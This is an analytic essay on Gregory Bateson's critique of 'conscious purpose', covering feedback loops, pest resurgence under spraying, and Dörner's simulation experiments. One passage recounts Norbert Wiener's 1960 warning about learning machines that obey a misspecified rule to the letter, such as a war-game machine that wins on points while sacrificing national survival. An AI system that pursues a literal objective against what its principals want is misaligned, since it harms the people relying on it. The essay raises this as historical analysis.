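# Gregory Bateson's critique of conscious purpose, compared with Goodhart's law

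## Bateson, cybernetics and the two texts of 1967 and 1968

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English-born anthropologist. In a London lecture of 1967 and a conference paper of 1968, he argued that people who deliberately pursue a goal notice the steps that lead to it but tend to miss the feedback loops (chains of causes that return to their start) to which those steps belong. He called this way of thinking "conscious purpose". Bateson thought that people who think this way could use modern technology to unbalance bodies, societies and ecosystems that had until then corrected themselves. Economists and computer scientists have since described a similar problem, known as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

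Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the collection that reprints both texts, discusses Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcohol from 1920 to 1933. A reformer who wants less drunkenness reasons in a straight line from banning the trade to ending the supply to reducing drinking. But people still wanted alcohol, and a new profession, the bootlegger, grew up to sell it to them. Police forces then changed to deal with the bootleggers. Bateson remarks that by the time the country came to debate repeal, one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to want the ban to stay. He offers no figures for how much of the supply the bootleggers restored, and his remark about the police is a guess. The case still illustrates his point, because the reformer's plan left out how drinkers, sellers and police would respond, and those responses decided a good part of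 the outcome.

### From New Guinea to the Macy conferences

Bateson came to anthropology from biology. His father, the geneticist William Bateson, named him after Gregor Mendel. He took his degree at Cambridge in 1925. His first fieldwork, among the Baining of New Britain, was by his own account a failure. He did better with the Iatmul, a people of the Sepik River in New Guinea. *Naven* (1936), his book about them, describes how the men put on flamboyant displays, the women's admiration encouraged the men to greater display, and the display drew the women back to watch. He named this kind of mutual escalation "schismogenesis". From 1936 he worked in Bali with the anthropologist Margaret Mead, whom he had just married.

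During the Second World War, Bateson served in the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency, and worked largely on radio propaganda that hid its true origin. *Conscious Purpose in 2010* (Guddemi, 2010), a sympathetic restatement of the 1968 paper, draws on a memoir by his daughter, Mary Catherine Bateson, to report that he thought the war justified but was deeply disillusioned by the trickery he had practised. In the 1950s, when he studied schizophrenia among patients and therapists in California, he saw people defend manipulation and even lobotomy as being in the patient's best interests. His distrust of well-meaning planners therefore began some twenty years before the two texts in which he tried to explain it.

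At a Macy Foundation conference in 1942, Bateson met the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who he recalls in his foreword were "talking excitedly" about feedback. He came to think that *Naven* had taken him to the edge of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, which centres on circular chains of cause. He had lacked the idea of negative feedback. Without it, the book could describe schismogenesis, in which two parties drive each other further and further, but could not explain why most households and villages do not break up. After the war he went to Frank Fremont-Smith of the Macy Foundation to ask for a conference on these ideas, and found that Fremont-Smith had just arranged one, with McCulloch in the chair. Bateson joined what became the Macy conferences on cybernetics, alongside the mathematicians Norbert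 Wiener and John von Neumann and the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson. He wrote that his debt to these people was evident in everything he had written since the war.

He carried the idea through an unusually varied career. From 1949 to 1962 he held the title of "ethnologist" at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, where he and three colleagues developed the "double bind" theory, which traced schizophrenia to contradictory messages that a person can neither obey nor escape. He kept octopuses in his living room for over a year, ran a dolphin laboratory in the Virgin Islands, and in 1963 moved to the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii, where he wrote both texts on conscious purpose. By 1968, according to Guddemi, he was already investigating whether industry might change the global climate.

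### Feedback and the steam engine

Bateson explains feedback using the governor of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull a linkage that narrows the steam valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. The balls then sink, the valve opens, and the engine speeds up again. (Bateson speaks of the fuel supply where an engineer would speak of steam.) Cause runs in a circle, from speed to balls to valve to steam and back to speed. The circle is useful because one link in it is inverted: the wider the balls swing, the less steam gets through.

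Whether an error in the engine's speed shrinks or grows depends on that link. Suppose the engine is running 10 revolutions a minute too fast, and each trip round the loop changes the error by *k* times its present size, so that an error of *x* becomes (1 + *k*)*x*. If *k* is −0.5, the error falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and dies away. This is negative feedback, which counters a change. If a mechanic connects the linkage the wrong way round, so that the balls open the valve as they rise, and *k* becomes +0.5, the error grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5. The engine speeds up until something breaks or the steam runs out. This is positive feedback, which enlarges a change. Bateson called unchecked acceleration of this kind "runaway".

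A negative *k* does not guarantee that the error will shrink. A governor with a *k* of −2.5 opposes every error but overcorrects, so the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, and the engine swings ever more widely between too fast and too slow. Bateson allows for this when he writes that a circuit with an inverted link, once it has a supply of energy, will correct itself "if you are lucky and things balance out".

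Bateson calls a system self-corrective, or "homeostatic", when its negative feedback keeps some variable within limits by changing others. The engine's speed, for example, stays level because the steam supply changes. Bateson held that the same description fits a human body keeping its temperature, a society, and an oak wood with its thousand or so species.

Bateson also credits the first cybernetic model to a naturalist, Alfred Russel Wallace, who he thought had seen this long before the engineers. In 1858 Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay announcing his own discovery of natural selection. In it he compared the struggle for existence to a steam engine that "checks and corrects any irregularities almost before they become evident". An animal with a serious deficiency finds life hard from the start and soon dies out, so the deficiency never develops far. Calling this a model is generous,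 because Wallace drew the comparison in one sentence and did not trace the circuit link by link. But it suited Bateson because it presents natural selection as a force that mainly keeps a species as it is, whereas most people think of selection as an explanation of change. In both of his texts on purpose, Bateson habitually asks what a living system is keeping constant.

### The London lecture

"Conscious Purpose versus Nature" began as a talk at the Congress on the Dialectics of Liberation, held from 15 to 30 July 1967 at the Roundhouse, a Victorian railway shed in north London. The psychiatrists R. D. Laing, David Cooper, Joseph Berke and Leon Redler organized it. All four were at odds with their profession, and they saw something in how families and hospitals treat a "mad" person that also went on in wars and racial conflict. Cooper (1968), in *The Dialectics of Liberation*, explains that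 they wanted theory and practice to meet. They invited Bateson and the philosophers Herbert Marcuse and Lucien Goldmann to represent theory, and Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power leader, to represent action. Bateson's subject was the destruction of the human environment.

Bateson fit awkwardly into such an event, because many in the audience had come to hear which side to take and he opened by declining to take one. He said that Western civilization had inherited a conflict between imperial Romans and downtrodden Palestinians, and that he wanted to understand the system that kept the conflict going rather than defend either side. Later in the talk he called politicians in power and politicians in protest "alike utterly ignorant" of the matters he was discussing. The printed lecture is loose and conversational. It covers the history of evolutionary theory and President Johnson's troubles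 in Vietnam, and includes a comic retelling of the Garden of Eden and a few sentences on LSD.

The film archive that holds the full transcript, catalogued as Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation* (1967), dates Bateson's lecture to 17 July 1967, the third day of the congress. It also records that Laing introduced the lecture and that the audience asked questions afterwards. Cooper's dates for the congress and the bibliography in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* agree with the archive. A footnote to the lecture in *Steps* wrongly gives the date as August 1968, and a 2018 web posting of Bateson's *Conscious Purpose versus Nature* (1968) repeats the footnote. Villon Films also holds the transcript of a panel on 19 July 1967 at which Bateson discussed ecological questions with the poet Allen Ginsberg and the television director Roy Battersby.

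The source of the August 1968 date is unclear. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's *World Views* (1968) lists Bateson at a symposium in Austria from 2 to 11 August that year, and someone may have confused the two events. The year could also have come from the congress volume, which Cooper edited and Penguin published in 1968, with Bateson's lecture second, after Laing's. Bateson's bibliography adds a 1969 American reprint titled *To Free a Generation*. The organizers condensed and tidied the speeches for print, so the published lecture is probably neater than what the audience heard.

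The corrected date shows that the lecture came before the paper. Bateson tried out the idea on a public audience in July 1967 and presented a more careful statement of it to specialists a year later. The footnote's date would make the lecture a popular version of a paper he had already presented.

### The conference paper

That statement is "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation". Bateson wrote it as the position paper to start discussion at a conference of the same name, which he chaired at Burg Wartenstein in Austria from 17 to 24 July 1968. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology, hosted the conference. According to Guddemi, the participants came from cybernetics, ecology, anthropology, education and the humanities. The paper has twenty numbered paragraphs, most of them only a few sentences long. The early ones deal with living systems in general, the middle ones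 with consciousness, and the later ones with why the matter had become urgent and what might help. The twentieth is a quotation from the Book of Job.

Bateson claimed more in the London lecture than in the conference paper. In the lecture he said that consciousness is "almost of necessity" blind to the systemic nature of the person who has it. In the paper he posed this as a question "of great scientific interest and perhaps grave importance", and wrote that consciousness "may well" contain systematic distortions. He added that the effects of consciousness on the rest of the mind are almost unknown, and that very little is known about the rules that determine which mental events become conscious. Where the two texts differ in tone, the paper is the better guide to what he thought he could defend. Neither text reports an experiment or data. Bateson calls his Eden story an explanatory device,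 and the same could be said of most of his other examples.

The conference never produced a volume of proceedings, although the footnote to the paper in *Steps* lists one as forthcoming from Knopf under the title *Our Own Metaphor*. The book published under that title in 1972 was a narrative of the week's conversations by Mary Catherine Bateson, who had taken part. Its subtitle describes it as "a personal account", and the Smithsonian Institution Press reissued it in 1991. Her father continued the discussion in July 1969, when he brought a group to the same castle for a ten-day meeting on the topic named in the title of the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *The Moral and Aesthetic Structure of Human Adaptation* (1969). McCulloch, whom he knew from the Macy conferences, attended again, along with the cybernetician Gordon Pask and the ecologist Barry Commoner.

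Another member of the Macy circle had already published a warning about misdirected purposes. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) discussed machines that learn and may find strategies faster than their programmers can follow. He imagined a machine that plays at war by rules that do not match what the country really wants. It might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including national survival. He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water, as ordered, until the boy nearly drowns. In both stories the instruction leaves something out and the machine follows it to the letter. Bateson placed the problem earlier, in the human planner, who needs no machine and may get exactly what he asked for. The planner leaves things out because his goal has already narrowed what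 he notices. Both men were also concerned with bad couplings. Wiener expected disaster wherever two agencies foreign to each other are joined in pursuit of a common purpose. Bateson's 1968 paper illustrates bad coupling with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where Alice has to hit a live hedgehog with a live flamingo and neither she nor the flamingo understands what the other is doing. Wiener's programmer could at least check the wording of his order, but Alice would have to learn about flamingos.

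## Self-correcting systems and how they run away

The first seven paragraphs of Bateson's conference paper explain how a living system holds itself steady and how it stops doing so, which is what Alice would have had to learn. He starts with growth, arguing that a species whose members could only just replace themselves would never recover from a bad winter, so any species that lasts must be able to produce more young than it needs. If nothing checks that surplus, it compounds. A population of 100 that doubles every year reaches 102,400 in ten years. Bateson calls the parts of a system that can grow like this "regenerative", and he includes arms races and schismogenesis as well as animal populations.

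In the London lecture he extended this claim to the organs, tissues and cells inside a body. That is too broad, because most nerve cells in an adult brain never divide again, although liver cells do multiply when the liver has lost tissue, and a tumour shows what happens when cells escape the checks on their growth. The paper claims only that every living system contains some regenerative parts, which is enough for the argument.

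These parts seldom grow out of control, because negative feedback loops hold them back. In an oak wood, when snails have a good year, they feed more thrushes, which then eat more snails. A runaway begins when such a loop fails and the variable it kept in check changes faster and faster. Bateson imagines someone killing off the thrushes, after which some of the wood's populations "run along exponential curves to a new stopping place". The new stopping place may be tolerable or disastrous. He suspected that all important physiological and social change was to some degree a slippage of this kind.

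### Constancy in one place, change in another

Bateson's second point, a French proverb reversed, is that the more a thing stays the same, the more it changes. One variable has to change to keep another steady, as the steam supply does in an engine with a governor. In a living system, the variable that changes usually belongs to other loops too, so the adjustment spreads. In his example, an outside force pushes on a variable, V1. To hold V1 where it was, the system alters V2 and V3. Those two may be tied to V4 and V5, which other loops control, and holding V4 and V5 steady can force changes in V6 and V7.

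Mountaineers go through much the same sequence. Thin air threatens the supply of oxygen to the tissues (V1). The climber breathes harder (V2), which also flushes carbon dioxide out of the blood (V3) and leaves the blood too alkaline (V4). Over the next few days the kidneys bring the acidity back towards normal by excreting bicarbonate (V6), and over some weeks the bone marrow makes extra red cells (V7). A climber who then returns to sea level is still adapted to altitude, and the body needs days or weeks to reverse these changes.

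Bateson regarded this spread as a kind of learning, with acclimation and addiction as special cases. After enough adjustment, the system depends on the disturbance it first resisted. A heavy drinker's nervous system, for instance, becomes more excitable to offset the sedation. If the drinking stops suddenly, the excitability remains and can cause seizures. *Adaptation, acclimation, addiction, remedy, etc*, a piece found among the manuscripts for Bateson's later book *Mind and Nature*, even calls adaptation "only another face of addiction".

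Prohibition is Bateson's social example of this dependence. Once bootleggers and police had arranged their working lives around the ban, repeal would disturb them as the ban had once disturbed drinkers. Guddemi writes only that the bootleggers "allegedly" fought repeal, which is sensible caution because Bateson names none who did. Bateson also assumes that American society kept the supply of alcohol constant. But negative feedback can restore nearly all of what a disturbance removes or only a tenth of it, so identifying the loop does not show how far Prohibition failed.

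Bateson concludes from these cases that "all biological change is conservative and all learning is aversive". On this view, a hungry rat that learns to press a lever for food is correcting its hunger. Psychologists call the food a reward because they have drawn a line around the rat and put the hunger inside it. Bateson thought this line was more or less arbitrary, and that people's idea of a conscious "self" rests on the same line. Someone who looks at the rat and its cage as one system sees a loop from stomach to paw to lever to food and back to the stomach, and the rat's purpose looks like one part of that loop.

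The weakness of the idea of self-correction is that after almost any change, an observer can find some variable that the change kept constant. For example, when a well-fed rat explores a new maze, one could say that it is correcting its boredom. The idea is testable only when someone names the variable beforehand, disturbs it and watches whether it returns.

### Early signals and harmful limits

Every runaway stops eventually, if only because the system breaks. Bateson's seventh paragraph is about how runaways stop. Suppose that deer in a forest without wolves multiply until the food runs out. Starvation ends the growth, but it leaves the survivors half-starved. By then the deer have stripped the forest so thoroughly that it may feed fewer of them than before, perhaps permanently. Bateson concludes that the controls in a living system have to respond to something that is harmless in itself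 and that changes before the damage begins.

Bateson uses breathing as his example. He writes that the reflexes of respiration respond to excess carbon dioxide, which he calls "relatively harmless", and not to a lack of oxygen, and that a diver who learns to ignore the signal runs serious risks. His account of the reflexes is largely right for a healthy person at sea level. Sensors in the brainstem react to the acidity that carbon dioxide produces, and a rise of about 5 per cent in its pressure in the blood markedly increases breathing. Other sensors, in the arteries of the neck, do react to a lack of oxygen, and they matter a great deal at high altitude, but they drive breathing strongly only after the oxygen pressure has fallen by about 40 per cent. Carbon dioxide is harmless only at the levels that normally prompt a breath. High concentrations cause confusion and then unconsciousness.

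The danger to divers is real, but its most common form differs a little from the one Bateson describes. His diver has trained himself to disregard the urge to breathe, whereas some people who dive on a single breath delay that urge by taking a series of fast, deep breaths beforehand. This adds very little oxygen, because the blood is already almost full of it, but it removes a lot of carbon dioxide. The diver's oxygen can then run low without any warning. Coming up adds to the danger, because the pressure on the lungs halves between ten metres and the surface. The oxygen pressure inside them drops too, and the diver may faint just below the surface.

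### A pest, its predator and a spray

People can also disable a loop by accident while they are trying to reduce the very thing it controls. Two equations show how a farmer might do this with an insecticide. Let *x* be the number of pests in a field and *y* the number of predators that eat them, and let *x*′ and *y*′ be the rates at which those numbers change:

*x*′ = *x*(*a* − *by*)

*y*′ = *y*(*dx* − *c*)

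Without predators, the pests multiply at rate *a*, and each predator lowers that rate by *b*. Without pests, the predators die off at rate *c*, and each pest raises their growth rate by *d*. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.01. Ten predators then cancel the growth of the pests, and 50 pests are just enough to sustain the predators. If the populations start at any other levels, they cycle. The pests increase, the predators increase after them, the pests crash, and the predators starve.

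The averages over such a cycle are still 50 and 10. Dividing the first equation by *x* gives the pests' growth rate per head, *a* − *by*. The pest population ends each full cycle where it began, so this rate must average zero, and the average of *y* must be *a*/*b*, which is 10. The same reasoning on the second equation gives an average *x* of *c*/*d*, which is 50. The average number of pests therefore depends only on the two constants that describe the predator, and not on the pests' own growth rate, *a*.

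Now the farmer sprays, and the insecticide kills both species at a rate of 0.3. The pests' growth rate falls from 1 to 0.7 and the predators' death rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The average number of pests becomes 0.8/0.01, or 80, and the average number of predators becomes 0.7/0.1, or 7.

| What the spray kills (rate 0.3) | Average pests | Average predators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 10 |
| Both species | 80 | 7 |
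| Only the pest | 50 | 7 |
| Only the predator | 80 | 10 |

The farmer would probably think at first that the spray was working. If the field starts with 50 pests and 10 predators, the pests drop to about 43. Then, with fewer predators around, the pests climb to about 134 before falling again.

A spray that kills only pests does no better in the long run. It kills pests that the predators would otherwise have eaten, so the predators dwindle from ten to seven, and the pests return to an average of 50. In effect, the farmer is paying for a chemical to kill the pests that three more predators would have eaten. If the predators disappear, nothing in the equations limits the pests. Under the same spray they grow exponentially at a rate of 0.7, and 50 of them become more than 1,600 in five units of time. The farmer could still wipe them out by killing them faster than they breed, at a rate above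 1.

Ecologists call the result for a spray that kills both species Volterra's principle, after the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) explains that he was trying to account for figures from Adriatic fisheries. The proportion of predatory fish rose when fishing declined during the First World War and fell back when the boats returned. The equations predict this shift because fishing, like the spray, kills both predators and prey. Critics disputed the fishery figures as early as 1927, so the match is not strong evidence for the model.

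The equations assume that pests never run short of crop, predators never eat their fill, and the spray falls continuously. They leave out migration, alternative prey and resistance to the chemical. A small added term, such as one for crowding among the pests, can make the endless cycles die away or grow. The principle survives more changes to the model than the cycles do. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, found it in several other kinds of model, including simulations that follow individual animals. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* proves it for a family of equations, on two conditions. The pests must not breed faster per head as they become denser, and each predator must eat more when there are more pests. Both conditions can fail in nature. A sparse population may grow faster per head as mates become easier to find, and some prey are toxic or get in the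 predator's way when they crowd together. The proof also concerns the point at which the two populations balance, so it is informative only if the populations settle there or average out to it.

Janssen and van Rijn (2021), in *Pesticides do not significantly reduce arthropod pest densities*, add several factors that the simpler model leaves out. Their basic model, with figures for thrips (small sap-feeding insects) and predatory mites, limits the pests' food supply and allows for predators becoming full. Without spraying, it gives a steady level of about 107 thrips per square metre. A constant spray that kills thrips at a rate of 0.1 a day and mites at half that rate raises the level to about 167. A spray that spares the mites leaves the level unchanged, as in the simpler model.

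Few crops stay in the field long enough for the populations to reach a steady level, so the researchers also simulated a season of 100 days, about five generations of the pest, with spraying every two weeks. For almost two generations the sprayed field had fewer pests on average than the unsprayed one, but over longer periods it had more. Very heavy spraying lowered the average, but only after it had wiped out the predators. A farmer who reaches that point has to keep spraying, a dependence much like the one Bateson saw in addiction. The increase in pests was smaller when the predators had a second kind of prey that the chemical did not affect, and when the pest was open to attack for only a short part of its life.

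### Resurgence in real fields

Entomologists have known this effect for decades as pest resurgence. Sánchez-Bayo (2021), in *Indirect Effect of Pesticides on Insects and Other Arthropods*, reports that when growers in California first used DDT against red scale, an insect that feeds on citrus trees, the DDT also killed a tiny parasitic wasp that had kept the scale in check. The scale population doubled within a year and then grew out of control. *Impact of Chemical Insecticide Application on Beneficial Insects in Maize* reports a similar pattern. Aphid colonies were denser in sprayed fields than in unsprayed ones, and fewer of the infested plants in the sprayed fields had predators on them.

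The brown planthopper, which attacks rice, has done damage on a far larger scale. It was a minor pest until the mid-1960s. According to *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic pesticides*, sharp cuts in spraying brought its natural enemies back and ended the problem in the 1980s and 1990s, but heavier use of insecticides has since set off new outbreaks across tropical Asia. In one of these, the infested area in Indonesia rose from 24,152 hectares in 2008 to 223,656 in 2011, and the area completely destroyed rose from 608 hectares to 36,065, according to official figures in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*. Spraying was not the only cause, because Indonesia was also promoting hybrid rice that proved especially vulnerable. The infested area fell to 30,174 hectares when the government dropped that policy and handed out resistant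 varieties, in a year that was also dry.

*Landscape structure influences natural pest suppression in a rice agroecosystem* describes an experiment in Bangladesh that came closer to isolating the effect of predators. Researchers released planthoppers into rice plots and caged some of the plots to keep predators out. Planthoppers multiplied quickly in the caged plots, where the rice lost 15.3 to 37.0 per cent of its grain. In the open plots they never reached damaging numbers. A cage also stops planthoppers from leaving, so the missing predators may not explain the whole difference.

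Reports of individual outbreaks are poor evidence of how often spraying backfires, because people rarely write up seasons without a resurgence. Janssen and van Rijn therefore gathered field trials that compared sprayed with unsprayed plots. They examined 444 publications in detail but could use only 25, partly because several trials had ended before the pest completed two generations. Where observers had recorded natural enemies in the plots, spraying made no significant difference overall to the number of pests, and in 46.6 per cent of those cases the pests increased. Where there was no record of natural enemies, spraying did reduce the pests, but there were very few such trials.

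These results support half of what the models predict. Spraying achieves little where predators already control the pest, but it does not usually leave the farmer with more pests. This may be partly because the trial plots were often close together, so predators could quickly move from an unsprayed plot into a sprayed one. Janssen and van Rijn also point out that many of the recorded predators may never have controlled the pest. The California growers, by contrast, lost a wasp that had been controlling theirs.

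### The balance of nature

Speaking in London, Bateson said that human beings were destroying "balanced natural systems." Ecologists have largely abandoned the idea that nature is balanced. Fires, storms and droughts strike most landscapes too often for them to settle into a fixed state, and wild populations fluctuate widely even without human interference. If nature has no balance, it is unclear what Bateson feared people would upset.

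Guddemi answers by drawing on the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. In the opening chapter of *Panarchy* (2002), Holling and two colleagues sorted people's assumptions about nature into several "myths", each of which they thought partly true. In "Nature Balanced", populations return to one equilibrium after a disturbance. In "Nature Anarchic", almost any push outside a small safe zone sets off a cascade. In "Nature Resilient", an ecosystem has several stable states. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear for years while fertilizer washes into it, then turn murky within a season and stay murky after the pollution stops. Holling preferred a fourth view, "Nature Evolving", in which the stable states themselves shift, sometimes abruptly.

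Guddemi argues that Bateson's paper already combines the first three. The regenerative parts it describes would produce anarchy by themselves, the governing loops account for the stability people observe, and the spreading adjustments let a system absorb a shock, up to a point. Guddemi would happily drop the word "homeostasis", which critics associate with older theories that treated a society as a single organism, with a head and obedient members, and so made hierarchy look natural. Bateson's loops require only that some value persists because others change, so an ecosystem or a society does not need clear boundaries like an animal's.

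This is a fair reading of the paper, and the lecture's remark about a "new stopping place" supports it. But Guddemi's reply cannot justify Bateson's claim in the same lecture that "any monkeying with the system is likely to disrupt the equilibrium". On Holling's account, a system absorbs many disturbances but gives way to a few, and it is hard to know which few.

It is still true, more narrowly, that where a particular loop holds down a particular variable, weakening the loop can set off a runaway. This narrower claim does not depend on any general balance of nature. The numbers of pests and predators in Volterra's equations never settle down, but the spray still raises the average number of pests. Anyone who makes the claim has to show that the loop exists, as the researchers in Bangladesh tried to do with their cages, rather than assume it does because the system is alive.

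### Wynne-Edwards and group selection

Bateson credits his point about starvation to the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, but most biologists came to reject the theory behind it. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals keep their numbers low enough to avoid exhausting their food. He thought they used territories, displays and rank to gauge how crowded they were, and bred less when numbers were high. On his account, this restraint evolved because groups that practised it outlasted groups that did not.

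Critics such as the ornithologist David Lack and the biologist George Williams had replied before Bateson wrote his paper. Suppose every bird in a flock could raise four chicks but stops at two for the good of the flock. A bird that raises four will leave more descendants, which will inherit its habits, and the restrained birds will soon be a minority. Restraint can prevail only if greedy flocks die out faster than greedy birds spread within them, and most biologists judged that this seldom happens. Territories do limit numbers in some species, but each bird can gain by defending its own.

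Guddemi does not address this objection, but much of Bateson's point does not depend on Wynne-Edwards. Starvation weakens the survivors and strips the pasture, however the animals' breeding habits evolved. But Bateson is wrong to go on to say that the controls of biological systems "must" respond to something harmless. Natural selection can build an early signal into a body, because an animal that takes a breath before it is in danger leaves more offspring than one that faints. It has no comparable way of building one into a herd, and wild populations often suffer hunger and disease. A farmer who wants an early signal therefore has to count the animals and look at the grass.

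## Why conscious purpose misses the loops: the argument and the experiments

A farmer is more likely to look at the grass if he thinks it is relevant to his goal. In paragraphs 8 to 17 of his conference paper, Bateson tries to explain why people overlook even the loops that will decide whether they succeed.

Paragraph 8 contrasts Alice's croquet with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. Neither player can predict the other's coin, but both know it will show heads or tails. Alice cannot even list what might happen next, because her flamingo twists round to look at her and the hedgehog unrolls and crawls away. Bateson calls such a game "meta-random", and he thought people who interfere with an ecosystem they do not understand are playing one. The comparison explains why ignorance is dangerous but not why it should last, since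 Alice might learn a good deal with practice. Bateson needed a reason why people with long experience of a forest or a society would still miss how it works, and he looked for it in consciousness itself.

### The argument step by step

The argument has six premises. Bateson gives the reasoning behind premise 1 in the London lecture and most of the rest in the paper.

1. A part of the mind cannot report on the whole of it. Consciousness is only a part, so it leaves most of the mind's activity out.
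2. A person's purposes largely decide what reaches consciousness.
3. The resulting picture of oneself and the world is therefore skewed, and not merely incomplete.
4. The skew hides circular causes. A planner reasons that B leads to C and C leads to D, so that B will bring about D. He sees "only arcs of circuits", where a circuit is a whole feedback loop and an arc is the stretch of it that leads to his goal.
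5. When he acts on this picture, he disturbs the loops it leaves out.
6. Modern technology enlarges the damage, and so does the human habit of altering the environment instead of adapting to it.

Bateson also assumes that consciousness affects what people do. If consciousness were like a television monitor, which shows a programme without changing it, a skewed picture would do no harm. He thought genetic evolution was free of this problem because nothing an animal learns or wants can rewrite the genes it passes on. But people change their customs on purpose, so mistakes in their picture of the world affect the changes they make.

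In the lecture, Bateson made the same argument through a story. Two apes called Adam and Eve live in a fertile garden and want a fruit that hangs out of reach. Adam stacks one box on another, climbs up and gets it. (Guddemi points out that the scene makes fun of Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees.) The apes are thrilled and conclude, "Make a plan, ABC and you get D". They begin to do everything that way. Soon the topsoil disappears, some of the plants become weeds, and gardening turns into hard work. Adam decides that he has sinned and that God is vengeful.

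The story doesn't explain why stacking boxes would make the garden lose its topsoil, which is the step that most needs explaining. Adam's complaint is more useful because it contains a prediction. Bateson claimed that people who ignore the system they belong to and end up in a mess blame either the rest of the system or themselves, and that neither response leads them to the loop.

### Missing from the picture, or broken in the world

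A loop can be missing from a planner's picture of a system without being broken in the world. When Bateson writes of arcs "cut off from their matrix by our selective attention", he is describing the picture, because attention alone cannot break a loop in a forest. A runaway requires a break in the world, such as the death of the thrushes that ate the snails.

People can overlook a loop without breaking it, or knowingly break one. The supporters of Prohibition overlooked bootleggers, but the loop that supplied Americans with alcohol kept working, which is largely why the plan went wrong. An engineer who disconnects a governor to get more speed knows which loop he is breaking. A farmer who sprays a field without considering the predators in it makes both mistakes, and this combination worried Bateson most.

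The usual consequences differ too. If a planner overlooks a loop that still works, the system counteracts the plan and the results disappoint. Breaking the loop can let the variable it controlled change unchecked. Overlooking a loop leads to breaking it only if the planner's action happens to damage one of its links, and Bateson does not indicate how often that happens. Experiments on what people notice can therefore show that people overlook loops, but only a study of the field or the forest can show that people have broken one.

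### The television set that reports on itself

To support the first premise, Bateson asked his audience to imagine a television set that reports on its own workings. Each report needs extra circuitry, and reporting on that circuitry needs still more. He concluded that the set can never report on everything, and that each addition will "actually decrease the percentage of total events reported".

Bateson was wrong about the percentage. Suppose a television set has 1,000 parts and needs two new parts to report on each part. With reports on 100 parts, the set has 1,200 parts and covers about 8 per cent of them. With reports on 1,000 parts, it has 3,000 and covers 33 per cent. The share keeps rising but never reaches half, because each report adds two parts to the total. In general, if each report takes *c* new parts, the share stays below 1/*c*. A mind built like this could become more aware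 of itself without ever becoming fully aware.

Complete self-knowledge is therefore impossible if every report requires more than one new part, but a planner does not need it. One warning lamp can monitor a whole engine, and a short paragraph can describe a governor well enough for someone to build one. Bateson's limit does not prevent anyone from learning about a particular loop. It also applies to a mind's knowledge of itself, whereas the loops that matter to a farmer are mostly outside his head. Guddemi notices this and replies that cybernetics treats information from inside and outside as parts of one process. But the endless series of reports on reports arises only when a system describes itself. A person's knowledge of an oak wood is limited instead by the size of the wood and the length of a human life.

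### From a narrow view to a missing loop

The second premise, that purpose guides attention, is much easier to defend. Bateson used himself as an example. While he lectured, he noticed who was following because he wanted the audience to hear him. He added that he might be getting only "a myth about this subject". An experiment that the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999 showed how strong the effect can be. People counted the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Purpose is not the only influence on attention, though, since people notice a loud bang or a toothache whatever they are trying to do.

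Bateson goes too far when he says that a picture selected in this way "must distort" how people adapt. A skewed picture does harm only if it leaves out something that matters to the decision. A road map leaves out nearly everything about the countryside, but that doesn't mislead a driver who wants to reach the next town, as it would someone deciding where to plant an orchard.

The argument's biggest gap is the next step, from a skewed picture to one without loops. Any incomplete picture will lack some loops, whatever its owner wants. If a loop has four links and a person has an even chance of noticing each of them, the chance of noticing all four is one in sixteen, but the same is true of a straight chain with four links. Purpose adds a reason why the missing link should so often be the one that leads back. A planner follows the chain from his action to his goal and stops there, because he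 has what he wants. He has less reason to ask how the result will change the conditions he started from.

This explanation fails when the goal itself depends on a return link. An engineer who wants an engine to run at a steady speed has to trace the governor's whole circuit, because the feedback keeps the speed steady. Engineers have deliberately designed such feedback for more than two centuries. Bateson also reached his conclusions about loops by conscious reasoning, which he set out in numbered paragraphs. He could reply that the engineer sees the one loop he is building and may miss all the others, such as the effect of cheap steam power on the demand for coal. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about which loops people miss, and how often.

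So the fourth premise follows from the first three only if we also assume that people usually regard return links as irrelevant to their goals. Bateson's wording is consistent with this, since he writes only that the circular nature of the world "tends to be imperceptible". Experiments can test whether this tendency exists.

### Tanaland and Lohhausen

In the simplest experiment, from the 1990s, the psychologist David Green asked people to explain why predator and prey populations rise and fall. Most described a one-way effect or an outside cause, and only a minority described each population affecting the other. This supports the claim that people overlook circular causes, but it counts against Bateson's explanation. Green's participants had no practical goal, such as catching or protecting the animals, so purpose can hardly have narrowed their view. People may simply find one-way explanations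 easier to think of.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave twelve people dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa, for ten simulated years. They could dig wells, buy tractors, improve medical care and change the hunting rules, and they had six sessions to study the region and give orders. The typical participant produced several good years and then a famine, because the population had grown faster than the food supply. When participants had the small animals that ate the crops hunted down, the leopards that had fed on those animals began to prey on the cattle.

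In a larger experiment, Dörner and three colleagues made 48 people mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated German town with about 2,000 variables, again for ten simulated years. Some mayors did far better than others, and intelligence test scores poorly predicted who would succeed. The successful mayors asked more often why things had happened. Training some of the participants beforehand helped little.

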